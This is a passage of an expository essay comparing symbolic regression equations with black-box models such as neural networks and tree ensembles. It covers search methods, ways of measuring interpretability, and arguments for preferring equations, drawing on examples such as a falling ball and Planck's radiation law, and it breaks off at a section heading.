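# Interpretable equations or black-box models in scientific prediction: the arguments and the evidence on generalisation

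## How symbolic regression finds an equation, and what it is compared with

In symbolic regression, a computer fits data by searching for a formula as well as the numbers in it. It produces an equation short enough to write on one line, such as a law relating the distance a ball has fallen to the time since its release. Neural networks and large collections of decision trees, which researchers call black-box models, can fit the same data, but they use thousands or millions of adjustable numbers that nobody can read as a relation between quantities. Many scientists prefer the equation because people can understand and check it, and because these scientists expect it to predict better outside the range of the data it came from. The two reasons need separate evidence, since how readable a model is does not determine how well it predicts.

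### From fitting constants to searching for the form

In ordinary regression, the analyst chooses the form of the equation before fitting it. Suppose someone drops a ball, measures how far it has fallen at 25 moments over three seconds, and decides to fit a straight line, $d = a + bt$, where $d$ is the distance in metres and $t$ is the time in seconds. Fitting sets the numbers $a$ and $b$, called free parameters. The computer looks for the values that minimise the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared gaps between the measured distances and the line's predictions. A graph of the ball's distance against time is curved, but this procedure can only produce a straight line because it adjusts $a$ and $b$ without changing the form of the equation.

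Symbolic regression searches through combinations of operators (arithmetic, trigonometric functions, exponentials, logarithms) without assuming the equation's structure beforehand (Bartlett, Desmond and colleagues, 2025, *Introduction to the Special Issue on Symbolic Regression in the Physical Sciences*). The analyst's main remaining choices are which variables and operators the search may use and how long a formula may be. Allowing too few variables or operators can rule out the right equation, while allowing too many slows the search and makes formulas that fit the noise more likely.

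Programs usually store a formula as an expression tree. In the tree for $(x + y) \times z$, the multiplication sign is at the top and has two branches. One ends in $z$, and the other leads to the plus sign, whose branches end in $x$ and $y$. The tree has five nodes, two operators and three variables, and this count can serve as the formula's complexity. PySR, an open-source program for symbolic regression, measures complexity this way by default. According to its *Features and Options*, each operator, constant and variable adds 1 to the complexity, and the user can raise that amount for any of them.

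The search is hard because there are so many possible trees. With the four arithmetic operators, and three variables and a constant to place at the ends of branches, there are 2,048 trees of five nodes, about 3.7 million of nine, and some 25 trillion of seventeen. Many are duplicates, such as $x + y$ and $y + x$, but removing them does not stop the growth. Some programs try every formula up to a small size. Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues (2026), in *ERBench*, a test suite for these methods, point out that such a program will find the true formula if it is short enough, but that the straightforward version can only reach expressions too small to be practical.

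### Genetic programming

Most programs therefore sample the possible formulas. The most prominent method is genetic programming, which is modelled on natural selection. The program starts with a population of random expression trees, nearly all of which fit the data very poorly. It computes each tree's error and favours the trees with lower error as parents of the next generation.

The program makes new formulas from old ones in two ways. In recombination, it cuts a branch from one tree and attaches it to another, so that a useful piece such as $t \times t$ can spread through the population. In mutation, it makes a small random change to a single tree, such as changing a plus sign to a multiplication sign or replacing a variable with a constant. PySR keeps 15 populations by default. It draws ten equations at a time, makes one mutated equation from each draw, and occasionally moves good equations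 from one population to another.

The program tunes the constants in a separate step. For the falling ball, the formula $2 \times t \times t$ has the right form, but its mean squared error is about 136, compared with 24.6 for the best straight line through the starting point. A program that compared the two before tuning the constants would discard the formula with the right form. So the program uses a numerical optimiser to tune the constants in promising trees, as ordinary regression would, and the 2 becomes 4.9. The whole cycle then repeats, covering hundreds of thousands of candidates even in a short run.

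Error alone is a poor guide, because a longer formula can nearly always fit a little closer by bending to the noise. One remedy is to add a charge for length. In the form that Kahlmeyer and colleagues give, the program minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(h(x_i), y_i\big) + \lambda\,\Omega(h),$$

where $h$ is the candidate formula, $L$ its error on one data point, $\Omega$ its complexity and $\lambda$ the price of complexity. The trouble is that somebody has to set $\lambda$. The other remedy puts off the decision: the program records the most accurate formula it has met at each level of complexity, and drops any entry that a simpler formula equals or beats. What remains is the Pareto front, the set of formulas for which no other is both simpler and more accurate.

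### Picking one equation from the front

A scientist can read through the front and choose by judgement. For an automatic choice, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, took the formula with the largest drop in the logarithm of the error per unit of added complexity. For the $i$-th formula on the front, with error $E_i$ and complexity $c_i$, the score is

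$$\text{score}_i = \frac{\ln E_{i-1} - \ln E_i}{c_i - c_{i-1}}.$$

The logarithm makes the rule respond to proportions, so that cutting the error from 100 to 10 counts for as much as cutting it from 1 to 0.1. An invented front for the falling ball, with measurements good to about half a metre, might look like this:

| Equation for $d$ | Complexity | Mean squared error (m²) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
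| $14.7$ | 1 | 173 | none |
| $11.0 \times t$ | 3 | 24.6 | 0.98 |
| $4.90 \times t \times t$ | 5 | 0.25 | 2.29 |
| $4.87 \times t \times t + 0.15$ | 7 | 0.24 | 0.02 |

The second row's score is $\ln(173/24.6)/2$, or 0.98. The third row cuts the error almost a hundredfold for two more nodes and scores $\ln(24.6/0.25)/2$, or 2.29. The last row also adds two nodes but reduces the error by only 4%, which is what an extra constant can be expected to achieve by fitting the noise in 25 measurements. The rule therefore returns $4.90 \times t \times t$. A straight line with a free starting value, $14.7 \times t - 7.35$, is not in the table because it also has five nodes and its error is about 11, compared with 0.25 for the third row.

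The rule can go wrong when an early step on the front is very steep. *Discover Mathematical Laws from Data*, PySR's introductory page, demonstrates the program on 100 points computed from $2.5382\cos(x_3) + x_0^2 - 0.5$. Going from a constant to $x_0^2$ cuts the error from 42.35 to 3.44 for two extra nodes, a score of 1.26. Because the data contain no noise, the full formula has zero error and an infinite score, so the rule selects it. If noise left the full formula with a mean squared error of 0.03, its score would fall to about 1.1, and the rule would return $x_0^2$ and lose the cosine. PySR's default setting guards against this by applying the rule only to equations whose error is within 1.5 times that of the most accurate one.

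### Other ways to search

Sparse regression is closer to ordinary regression. The analyst writes down a library of terms, perhaps $x$, $x^2$, $xy$ and $\sin x$, and the program fits a coefficient to each while pushing most of them to zero. SINDy, a well-known method of this type, finds equations that describe how a system changes over time. Such methods can return only combinations of terms in the library.

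Researchers can train a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on many formulas, each paired with points computed from it, until it can turn a set of points into a formula symbol by symbol. *SymbolicLM* (2026) trains language models to do this. A single pass through the trained network can then replace a long search, but Kahlmeyer and colleagues found that three such systems failed on a function as simple as $x^2$ when the data moved away from the range used in training.

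General-purpose language models can also propose formulas, drawing on the scientific literature they have absorbed. In *LLM-SR* (Shojaee, Meidani and colleagues, 2024), the model reads a short description of the problem and writes a small Python function with blanks for the constants. An optimiser fills in the blanks, and the method ranks the results by mean squared error and puts the better ones into the next prompt as examples. Other methods give the model a narrower job. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (Saveliev, Holt and colleagues, 2026) has it suggest terms for a linear model and then scores each term separately. *Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets it choose only the variables, operators and search depth, and leaves the formulas to PySR.

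King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, traces the idea of a machine that finds equations to BACON, a series of programs by Patrick Langley, Gary Bradshaw, Jan Żytkow and Herbert Simon. BACON rediscovered the forms of known laws by searching for ratios, products and differences that stay constant. John Koza popularised genetic programming in the early 1990s. In 2009 Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson used a program that became known as Eureqa to recover conservation relations from recordings of moving systems. AI Feynman followed in 2020. It checks physical units and looks for symmetries, with the help of a neural network, to break a problem into smaller ones before it searches. PySR came out in the same year. More recent systems use agents, which are language models that run tools in a loop. The agent in *SR-Scientist* (Xia, Sun and Liu, 2025) writes code to analyse the data,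 submits an equation for evaluation and revises it, for up to 25 turns in each of 40 rounds. Agents can also ask for new data, which a search on a fixed table cannot do. *How AI Agents Discover Scientific Equations* (Zhou, Wadekar and Zaldarriaga, 2026) describes how an agent working with physicists found a general formula for the scattering of water waves in March 2026, by testing each guess against exact calculations and repairing those that failed.

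### The rival models

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple units. Each unit forms a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and applies a fixed nonlinear function to that sum. Training adjusts all the weights together, in small steps, to lower the error. The finished network is also a formula that one could print, but King explains that printing it would not help, because what the network has learned is spread over a great many weights and a single weight generally has no scientific meaning.

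The other two rivals consist of decision trees, which have nothing to do with expression trees. A decision tree sends each case through a run of yes-or-no tests (is the temperature above 20 degrees?) and predicts the average of the training cases that ended up in the same place. One small tree is easy to read. A random forest averages hundreds of them, each grown on a different random sample of the data. Boosted trees work in sequence, with each new tree fitted to the errors that the earlier ones left behind. Both are often very accurate on tables of measurements, and in both the readability of the single tree is gone. (How long a formula can get before it has the same problem is a question about what makes an equation interpretable.)

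Equation-based and black-box methods overlap somewhat. Cranmer and colleagues trained a neural network, fitted equations to the functions inside it (called distillation), and then used the equations in place of the network.

### Measuring the error

Mean squared error comes in squared units, so authors often report its square root, or else the mean absolute error, which averages the sizes of the gaps without squaring them. These errors are hard to interpret without knowing how widely the quantity itself varies. $R^2$ takes that variation into account. It is 1 minus the ratio of the model's mean squared error to the mean squared error from always predicting the average. A perfect model has an $R^2$ of 1, and the constant 14.7 in the falling-ball table has an $R^2$ of 0. The line $11.0 \times t$ reaches 0.86 even though it has the wrong shape, and $4.90 \times t \times t$ reaches 0.9986. On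 new data, $R^2$ can fall below zero if the model predicts worse than the average would.

Any flexible model can fit the data it was built on, so researchers divide their data into three sets. They use the training set to fit the parameters and, in symbolic regression, to find the form of the equation. They use the validation set to choose between finished candidates, such as neural networks of different sizes or equations on the Pareto front. They keep the test set aside until those choices are made. Xie and colleagues divided their data this way to predict how many charging cycles a lithium-ion cell would last from a change in its discharge curve over the first 100 cycles. On 40 test cells, their equation had an $R^2$ of 0.83 and a root mean squared error of 0.077 in the base-10 logarithm of the lifetime, which means it was typically off by a little under 20%.

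The meaning of a test score depends on where the test data come from. If the analyst sets aside some of the 25 falling-ball measurements at random, the test is in-domain, because the held-out times lie between zero and three seconds like the rest. A measurement at ten seconds would be out-of-domain. At that time the line predicts 110 metres and the squared formula 490, a gap that cannot be foreseen from in-domain scores. Zhou and colleagues compared five symbolic regression programs with four ordinary regression methods in-domain on the water-wave problem, using 750 training points and 250 test points from the same distribution. A random forest did about as well as several of the symbolic programs, none of which found the exact formula. That result applies only to accuracy within the sampled range. The 129 synthetic problems that Xia and colleagues used have both kinds of test set, so each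 equation gets one score inside the range of its training data and another outside it.

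## What makes an equation interpretable

Papers on symbolic regression nearly always call their equations interpretable but seldom define the word. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argued that researchers use it for several distinct properties and should state which one they mean. Rowan and Doostan (2025), in *On the definition and importance of interpretability in scientific machine learning*, reviewed 16 works on finding equations from data. All 16 linked interpretability to a short formula made of familiar functions. Eight also took it to mean that a reader could easily see how the formula behaves over a wide range of inputs, and only two took it to mean that the formula's terms had a known physical meaning.

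### Readable, analysable, meaningful

An equation is readable if a person can take in the whole equation and work out a prediction from it in a reasonable time. Lipton calls this simulatability. One could test a new formula by giving someone the inputs and a calculator. The equation for the falling ball, $d = 4.90 \times t \times t$, passes easily. After two seconds, the ball has fallen 19.6 metres.

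An equation is analysable if someone can derive its behaviour from its form, without trying inputs one by one. That behaviour includes which inputs give the equation a value, what happens as each input shrinks to zero or becomes very large, the sign of the output, and whether the output rises or falls as an input increases (the sign of the derivative). The form also shows whether the units agree on both sides. For the falling ball, the distance is zero at release and never negative. The derivative, $9.80 \times t$, is the speed, and it grows without limit. Air resistance stops a real ball from accelerating forever, so the analysis also shows that the equation must fail for long enough falls. The units balance if 4.90 is in metres per second squared.

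An equation is meaningful if its variables, constants and terms stand for quantities or processes in the system. A practical test is whether someone in the field can say what each part stands for and could measure each constant another way. In d = 4.90t², which gives the distance in metres that an object falls from rest in t seconds, 4.90 is half the acceleration due to gravity, which one can also measure with a pendulum.

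The third property depends on what the symbols stand for, as a thought experiment by Rowan and Doostan shows. Suppose that a program fits the bending $u$ of a beam under a force $F$ with

$$u = \lambda_1 F - \lambda_2 F^2.$$

An engineer will recognise the first term as ordinary elastic bending and the second as the beam getting stiffer as it bends further. Setting the derivative to zero shows that beyond $F = \lambda_1/2\lambda_2$ a larger force would bend the beam less, which is absurd, so the engineer will not use the formula there. If $F$ were instead hours of study and $u$ a test score relative to the average, the formula would be just as readable and have the same turning point, but nobody could say what the two terms represent, and a drop in marks after too many hours might well be real. A reader can find the turning point from the formula in either case, but needs knowledge of the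 system to decide whether to believe it.

Rowan and Doostan count a model as interpretable only if someone can derive it from the basic principles of its field, or if it fills in an empirical part of a model that has such a derivation. By that standard, Kepler's third law, published in 1619, became interpretable about 70 years later, when Newton derived it. They accept that a truly new law cannot be interpretable when it is discovered. This seems stricter than necessary. The law's variables had a meaning from the start, because Kepler's readers knew what a planet's period and the size of its orbit were. They could not explain why the square of the period should be proportional to the cube of the orbit's size, and Newton's derivation later gave the exponents and the constant their meaning.

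### Counting the parts

Researchers usually measure interpretability by size. *GENSR* (2026) counts the symbols in the final equation, and *Complex Equation Learner* (2026) counts the nodes in its expression tree. These counts are at best a proxy for readability, and they depend on how one writes the formula. The expression $x \times (y + z)$ has five nodes, while the equivalent $x \times y + x \times z$ has seven. Kacprzyk and van der Schaar (2024) point out in *Shape Arithmetic Expressions* that changing units can also alter the count. The gas law $P = nRT/V$ needs two more nodes if the temperature is in Celsius, because one has to add 273.15 to it.

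It would be reasonable to reply that readability belongs to the written formula, so a measure of it ought to change when the writing does. The trouble is that the count can change in the wrong direction. Desmond (2025), in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, describes a test on 100,000 noiseless points from an undisclosed function. A program that tries every formula up to a size limit returned $0.3989 \times 0.6065^{x^2}$, which has seven nodes and two free parameters. Up to rounding, this is the bell curve of the standard normal distribution, which textbooks write as

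$$\frac{e^{-x^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}.$$

The textbook form has twelve nodes and no free parameters. It is the worse of the two by node count, but a statistician will recognise it at once, and will probably have to work out that the 0.6065 in the other form is $1/\sqrt{e}$.

Counting free parameters has two faults. First, the count can include redundant parameters. For example, $\theta_1 \times \theta_2 \times x$ is equivalent to $\theta \times x$, but has two parameters instead of one. *Equality Graph Assisted Symbolic Regression* (2025) cites an earlier study that found redundant parameters in the output of popular programs. Simplifying the formulas with SymPy, a standard algebra package, sometimes increased the number. Second, the count ignores the form of the equation, so $\sin(e^{\cos x})$ scores zero despite its nested functions. *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression* (2022) makes this objection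 to statistical criteria that penalise only parameters.

Counting how deeply functions are nested would flag that formula. Some evidence supports this measure. In *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020) fitted a readability score to survey answers, and each nested function lowered the score far more than an extra node did. But rewriting an equation can also change this count without changing the equation's values, since $e^{2\ln x}$, which nests one function inside another, equals $x^2$ for every positive $x$.

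In *Complexity Measures for Multi-objective Symbolic Regression*, Kommenda, Beham and colleagues (2021) tried to account for nesting in a single complexity score. They compare $e^{\sin\sqrt{x}}$, which has four nodes, with $7x^2 + 3x + 5$, which has nine but is surely easier to understand. In their measure, a constant scores 1 and a variable 2, addition sums the scores of its branches, and a sine or exponential raises 2 to the power of the score of the expression inside it. They report scores of 65,536 for the nested formula and 17 for the quadratic. Kacprzyk and van der Schaar object that the rules look arbitrary, and that it is hard to see what assumptions would make one formula nearly 4,000 times as complex as the other. The scores are also sensitive to the rules. The figure of 65,536 is right if a square root squares the score of the expression beneath it, but the rule printed in the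 paper cubes that score, which would give $2^{256}$, a number with 78 digits. On one test problem, the most accurate formulas averaged 47 nodes when the search minimised this measure and 21 when it minimised length alone.

Description length is the most principled of the stand-ins. It is the amount of information needed to state the equation plus the amount needed to state its errors on the data:

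$$L(D) = L(H) + L(D|H),$$

where $H$ is the equation and $D$ the data. In Desmond's version, a tree of $k$ nodes that uses $n$ distinct symbols costs $k \ln n$ units, and the values of the constants cost extra. Complexity and error are then in the same currency, so nobody has to invent an exchange rate between them. (Whether a small total is a reason to expect good predictions on new data is a separate matter.) As a measure of what people can read it has the same weakness as the other counts. With a tangent in the set of allowed functions, $\tan x$ has two nodes and two symbols and costs $2\ln 2$, or 1.4 units. Without one, the same function is $\sin x/\cos x$, with five nodes and four symbols, and costs $5\ln 4$, or 6.9. Even $\theta x$ and $x/\theta$, which can fit exactly the same lines, may have different description lengths.

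Researchers in the field acknowledge problems with how they measure interpretability. Desmond calls the usual definitions of complexity "largely arbitrary", and Bartlett and colleagues list defining simplicity or interpretability objectively among the field's challenges. *Discovering interpretable elastoplasticity models via the neural polynomial method enabled symbolic regressions* (2023) notes that there is no agreed definition of an equation's complexity, and then uses the node count. A 2022 competition between symbolic regression programs also used the node count. Its simplicity score, as de Franca, Virgolin and colleagues describe it in *SRBench++*, is $-\log_5$ of the number of nodes after simplification by SymPy, rounded to one decimal place, so formulas of 24 and 27 nodes tie. *Interpretable Symbolic Regression for Data Science* (2023), an analysis of the same competition, acknowledges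 that some constructions make a formula hard to interpret while adding little to its size.

Kacprzyk and van der Schaar propose rules in place of a score. Any function of one variable is acceptable because people can plot it, and applying such a function to an acceptable expression gives another acceptable expression. Arithmetic can join two acceptable expressions only if they share no variables, so that a reader can study each separately and then combine the results. By their count, 86 of 100 physics equations in a standard test collection can be written this way. The rules allow $x \times (y + z)$ but not $x \times y + x \times z$, which at least favours the more readable version. They also allow $e^{\sin\sqrt{x}}$, because it has only one variable.

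### Hard cases

A weighted sum of a hundred measurements has 399 nodes, too many for anyone to take in. Virgolin and colleagues limited formulas to 100 nodes because they considered larger ones "definitely" not interpretable. But the sum is about as easy to analyse as a formula can be, because each weight is the derivative of the output with respect to its input. Its terms may also be meaningful. If the sum calculates a building's electricity use by multiplying the hours each appliance runs by the power it draws, each term is the electricity one appliance uses. Lipton warns against taking weights at face value, though. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

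The nested formula $e^{\sin\sqrt{x}}$ has the opposite profile. It fits in a corner of the page, and few people could sketch it from memory. Yet its behaviour is easy to derive. It has a value only when $x$ is zero or more, it starts at 1, and it stays between $1/e$ and $e$, or about 0.37 and 2.72. It peaks at $x = (\pi/2)^2$, about 2.5, and next at about 61.7, with the waves getting longer forever. What it lacks is meaning, unless something in the system really oscillates in that way. Kacprzyk and van der Schaar came across a real case when they used PySR to fit the stress in a stretched aluminium bar at 300°C. A straight line had an $R^2$ of only 0.529. The best formula they list reached 0.970:

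$$y = 168\cos\big((7.23 - \cos(e^{-421x}))(x - 2.03)\big) - 88.1.$$

An engineer could describe such a curve by saying that the stress rises steeply while the metal is elastic, then more slowly as it deforms permanently, but a cosine inside a cosine doesn't correspond to anything in the bar.

Materials science supplies a stranger example. Muckley, Saal and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable models for extrapolation in scientific machine learning*, multiplied powers and logarithms of input variables together at random and used the best product as the only input to a straight-line fit. For the melting temperature of compounds of two elements, the product they list is

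$$\frac{\ln(\text{modeColumn}) \times \text{rangeMeltingT}^{1/2}}{\text{modeNValence}^{2} \times \text{modeSpaceGroupNum}^{1/4}}.$$

"Mode" here means the value for the element that makes up most of the compound. The four variables are that element's column in the periodic table, the difference between the melting temperatures of the two pure elements, the main element's number of valence electrons, and the catalogue number of its crystal structure. With 14 nodes, the formula is short enough to read, and Muckley and colleagues are right that readers can immediately see which variables it uses.

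The formula can also be analysed, and the analysis exposes serious faults. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so the whole product is zero whenever the main element comes from column 1, as lithium and sodium do. Every such compound gets the same predicted melting temperature, whatever the other element is. The product is in square roots of a degree, and Muckley and colleagues placed no constraint on units. The crystal structure number is a label from a list that runs from 1 to 230, so its fourth root does not measure anything. The fourth root also makes little difference for most metals, since the three most common structures are numbers 194, 225 and 229, whose fourth roots all lie between 3.7 and 3.9. The product does carry information, since its squared correlation with melting temperature is 0.47, against 0.25 for the best single variable in the original data, but it is hard to see what anyone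 could learn from it about melting. The same study's formula for the heat capacity of molecules makes more physical sense, because it contains a vibrational energy and a rotational constant, and molecules store heat by vibrating and rotating, though its exponents of 1/2, 3/4 and 1/3 remain unexplained.

Neural networks are not unreadable by nature, since the trouble with printing one out is the number of weights. A network with one input and a single S-shaped (sigmoid) unit has only four parameters:

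$$y = b + \frac{w}{1 + e^{-(ax + c)}}.$$

If $a$ and $w$ are positive, $y$ rises from $b$ to $b + w$ as $x$ increases, and reaches the halfway point at $x = -c/a$, where its slope is $aw/4$. With $b = 0$ this is the logistic curve of population growth, in which $w$ is the largest population the environment can support and $a$ is the growth rate. So this network is readable and analysable, and when it describes population growth it is also meaningful.

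Slightly larger networks are already much harder. Rowan and Doostan discuss one that other researchers had trimmed until it fitted on a line. It gives the energy $\Psi$ stored in a stretched elastic material from three measures of its deformation, $I_1$, $I_2$ and $J$:

$$\begin{aligned}\Psi = {} & 0.398J - 6.686 + 3.095\ln\big[1 + (1+e^{-1.356I_2})^{1.314} \\ & \times (1+e^{0.755I_1})^{0.515}\,(1+e^{0.135I_1-0.319I_2-0.329J})^{1.874}\big].\end{aligned}$$

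Few people would call this equation readable. With some patience, one can still work out that if $I_1$ becomes large while the other two stay fixed, the energy rises linearly, by about 2 units for each unit of $I_1$. Rowan and Doostan consider the equation interpretable because stored energy has a clear role in mechanics, and they would say the same of a large, unreadable network in its place. But that role gives meaning only to the output, not to any of the eleven fitted numbers.

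An equation can also be hard to interpret because of its inputs. Some researchers first train an autoencoder, a network that compresses many measurements into a few numbers from which it can reconstruct them, and then look for an equation relating those numbers. Suppose they find that one of the numbers, $z$, obeys $d^2z/dt^2 = -4z$. Anyone who has studied physics can recognise a steady oscillation, but if the network computed $z$ from the pixels of a video, $z$ has no units and nobody knows what is oscillating. Such models don't meet Lipton's criterion of decomposability, which requires an intuitive explanation for every input, parameter and calculation. The equation could become meaningful if someone showed that $z$ follows, say, the angle of a pendulum in the video, although the network would still be needed to compute $z$.

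### Explanation, cause and accuracy

A post-hoc explanation is a separate account of a black-box model, made after training. One example is a map of the pixels that most affect an image classifier's output. Lipton cautions that such a map describes the model only near one input and can look very different after a single pixel changes. A formula can also be a post-hoc explanation, and *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) describes approximating a trained network with one for this purpose. If the network still makes the predictions, the formula is wrong about the network wherever the two disagree. This kind of error can't occur when the formula replaces the network, as in distillation, because the formula is then the model itself.

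A formula can also be clear without describing causes. Lipton recounts the case of a model, trained on hospital records, that gave pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they also had asthma. The association was real, because patients with asthma had received more aggressive treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the care that kept them alive. A doctor could notice that something was wrong because the input's meaning and the direction of its effect were clear, but finding out why required knowing how the hospital treated these patients.

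Some researchers judge interpretability by whether a program finds the true formula. *Dimension Reduction for Symbolic Regression* (2025) uses recovery, the share of test problems on which a program finds the formula that generated the data, as its proxy for interpretability. *Scaling Up Unbiased Search-based Symbolic Regression* (2025) treats interpretability and good prediction on new data as separate goals, and reports that recovery has become an accepted check because of the goal of interpretability. Recovery is worth measuring, but a true formula can be too long to read, or short and still leave the mechanism unexplained. Rowan and Doostan note that scientists knew the simple ideal gas law for decades without learning from it how molecules behave.

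A false formula can have all three properties. The straight line $d = 11.0 \times t$ from the falling-ball example is readable and analysable, and its one constant has a clear meaning, a steady speed of 11 metres per second, but the ball never falls at a steady speed. High accuracy doesn't show that a formula is true either. Muckley and colleagues' formula for the weight of a fish, $\ln(\text{width}) \times \text{length}_2^2 \times (\text{height}/\text{length}_3)^{1/2}$, where the subscripts mark different length measurements, has a squared correlation of 0.98 with the measured weights. Yet if a fish 4 centimetres wide doubled in every dimension, its volume would increase eightfold and the formula's value only sixfold.

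## The arguments for preferring an equation, and the objections

Many scientists would choose an equation over a neural network that predicts equally well, because they could check the equation before using it, connect it with existing theory, see how to refute it, share it and find its mistakes. These reasons are separate from the claim that equations extrapolate better.

### Checking a formula before using it

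Scientists usually know something about a system before they have a model of it, such as how it behaves at extremes or that it conserves energy. If the model is an equation, they can work out whether it agrees with that knowledge for all inputs at once, whereas with a black-box model they can generally only try inputs one by one. Checking an equation this way lets them reject some bad models without taking new measurements.

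Planck's radiation formula is a good example because it began as a fit to measurements. In October 1900, Max Planck modified an earlier formula by Wilhelm Wien to match new data on how strongly a perfectly absorbing object glows at each frequency. He did not yet have a physical derivation. In terms of frequency, his formula is

$$B = \frac{a\nu^3}{e^{b\nu/T} - 1},$$

where $B$ is the intensity at frequency $\nu$, $T$ is the absolute temperature, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data.

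At low frequencies $b\nu/T$ is small. Since $e^x$ is close to $1 + x$ when $x$ is small, the denominator is close to $b\nu/T$, and

$$B \approx \frac{a}{b}\,\nu^2 T.$$

The intensity is then proportional to the temperature, as the new measurements showed. When $b\nu/T$ is 0.1, this approximation is about 5% too high. At high frequencies $e^{b\nu/T}$ is so large that subtracting 1 hardly matters, and

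$$B \approx a\nu^3 e^{-b\nu/T}.$$

This is Wien's formula, which already fitted the high-frequency measurements. When $b\nu/T$ is 10, it differs from Planck's by less than 0.005%.

Conservation of energy supplies another check, because an object with a finite amount of energy cannot radiate infinite power. Adding up the intensity over all frequencies, with $x = b\nu/T$, gives

$$\int_0^\infty B\,d\nu = a\left(\frac{T}{b}\right)^4 \int_0^\infty \frac{x^3}{e^x - 1}\,dx = \frac{\pi^4 a}{15\,b^4}\,T^4.$$

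The total over all frequencies is finite and grows as the fourth power of the temperature, as physicists already knew from thermodynamics. The low-frequency approximation fails this check when applied at every frequency, because $\nu^2$ keeps growing and the total is infinite. The units are also consistent if $b$ is in kelvin-seconds, because the exponent is then a pure number.

But a wrong formula can pass most of these checks. Wien's formula has consistent units, and its total over all frequencies, $6aT^4/b^4$, is finite and grows as the fourth power of temperature. At low frequencies, however, it approaches $a\nu^3$, which doesn't depend on temperature, so heating the object further would add almost nothing to its glow at those frequencies. Physicists found this error by measuring. Checks of this kind catch errors only where someone already knows the answer. Bartlett and colleagues warn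 that symbolic regression can still return formulas that are mathematically correct but physically meaningless.

One can also build some of this knowledge into a black-box model, for example by forcing its output to rise with temperature. That works for properties that somebody thought of before training. With an equation, a reader can check years later for a property that nobody had in mind. (Symbolic regression programs can also use known limits, symmetries and units to narrow their search. A formula found that way will pass those checks automatically, so passing them is no longer evidence in its favour.)

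### Building theory

Theories in physics consist largely of stated relations between quantities, and physicists extend them by deriving one relation from others. An equation is already in the right form for this, unlike a list of a million weights. It seems to follow that a black-box model can't become part of a theory, however well it predicts.

Planck's formula is again the best case. In December 1900 he derived it by assuming that the vibrating charges in matter take up energy only in portions of size $h\nu$. The derivation gives the two fitted constants a meaning:

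$$a = \frac{2h}{c^2}, \qquad b = \frac{h}{k},$$

where $c$ is the speed of light, $h$ is the constant now named after Planck, and $k$ relates temperature to energy. Rearranging gives $h = ac^2/2$ and $k = ac^2/2b$. Dividing the gas constant by $k$ gives the number of molecules in a mole, and Planck's figure was within 3% of the modern value. He had estimated the number of molecules in a gas from the glow of a hot cavity. A neural network fitted to the same measurements might have predicted the glow just as well, but nobody could have read $a$ and $b$ out of its weights.

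Some programs now try to automate the connection between formulas and theory. Cristina Cornelio of Samsung AI described two of them in a talk listed in *Symbolic regression in the physical sciences*, the Royal Society's programme for a meeting in April 2025. AI-Descartes finds candidate formulas from data and then uses logical reasoning to pick those that agree best with established axioms. AI-Hilbert applies the data and the axioms as constraints at the same time.

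Black-box models have contributed to theory too, though, and the philosopher Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, describes two cases. In the first, mathematicians suspected a link between the geometry of a knot and its signature, a whole number that captures something of how the knot is tangled. They trained a neural network to predict the signature from geometric measurements. It was right about 78% of the time, against 25% for guessing, so there was probably something to find. They then calculated which inputs affected the network's error most, and three stood out. From these the mathematicians defined a new quantity, the slope, and guessed a relation. They found counterexamples, revised the guess and proved that for every knot $K$ of a certain broad class,

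$$|2\sigma(K) - \text{slope}(K)| \le c\,\text{vol}(K)\,\text{inj}(K)^{-3},$$

where $\sigma$ is the signature, vol and inj are two further geometric measures, and $c$ is a constant.

The second case is forecasting where aftershocks will follow an earthquake. Seismologists score these forecasts by the chance that a model ranks a place that had an aftershock above one that did not. Guessing scores 0.5, the best existing theory scored 0.583, and a neural network scored 0.85. The researchers compared the network's forecasts with known physical quantities and found that three measures of stress, which geophysicists had not considered relevant, accounted for nearly all the variation in the forecasts.

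Duede argues that the networks' opacity did no harm here because nobody relied on the networks to justify the results. The theorem has a proof, and the revised earthquake theory has to be judged on its own physics and forecasts. Opacity becomes a problem when the network's output is itself the finding, as with a predicted protein structure.

This is a convincing answer to anyone who thinks black-box models are useless for theory, but a weaker one to someone who prefers equations as the end product. The network helped both the mathematicians and the seismologists decide where to look, and they then replaced it with something readable. The mathematicians finished with an inequality, and the seismologists with named physical quantities.

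### Exposing a model to refutation

Kahlmeyer and colleagues appeal to the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a theory is scientific because it makes bold predictions that experiments could refute. An equation gives an exact value for every input it allows, including untested conditions, so one careful measurement could show that it is wrong. On this view, an equation is better science than a model that only summarises existing data.

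A trained neural network gives an exact value for every input, just as an equation does, so its predictions can also be tested. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, argues that predictive models are easier to contradict than explanatory ones, because one can observe directly whether they predict accurately. An equation with several free parameters can also escape refutation for a while if its supporters keep refitting it.

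An equation does give a better idea of what went wrong when its predictions fail. Wien's formula and Planck's differ only by the 1 in the denominator, which matters only at low frequencies. A physicist who saw Wien's formula fail there knew which changes to consider and which parts to leave alone. If a neural network had failed there, the usual remedy would have been to train it on the new measurements, which might have fixed the predictions but would have spread the changes over all its weights.

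Equations also help people decide where to test. Kahlmeyer and colleagues give the example of $x^2$ and $x^2 + \log x$. At $x = 100$ their values are 10,000 and about 10,004.6, so with a little noise a test there would refute neither. At $x = 0.1$ they are 0.01 and about −2.29. Anyone who can see both formulas knows to measure at small $x$. With two black-box models, people would have to search for a disagreement by trying inputs.

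### Passing it on

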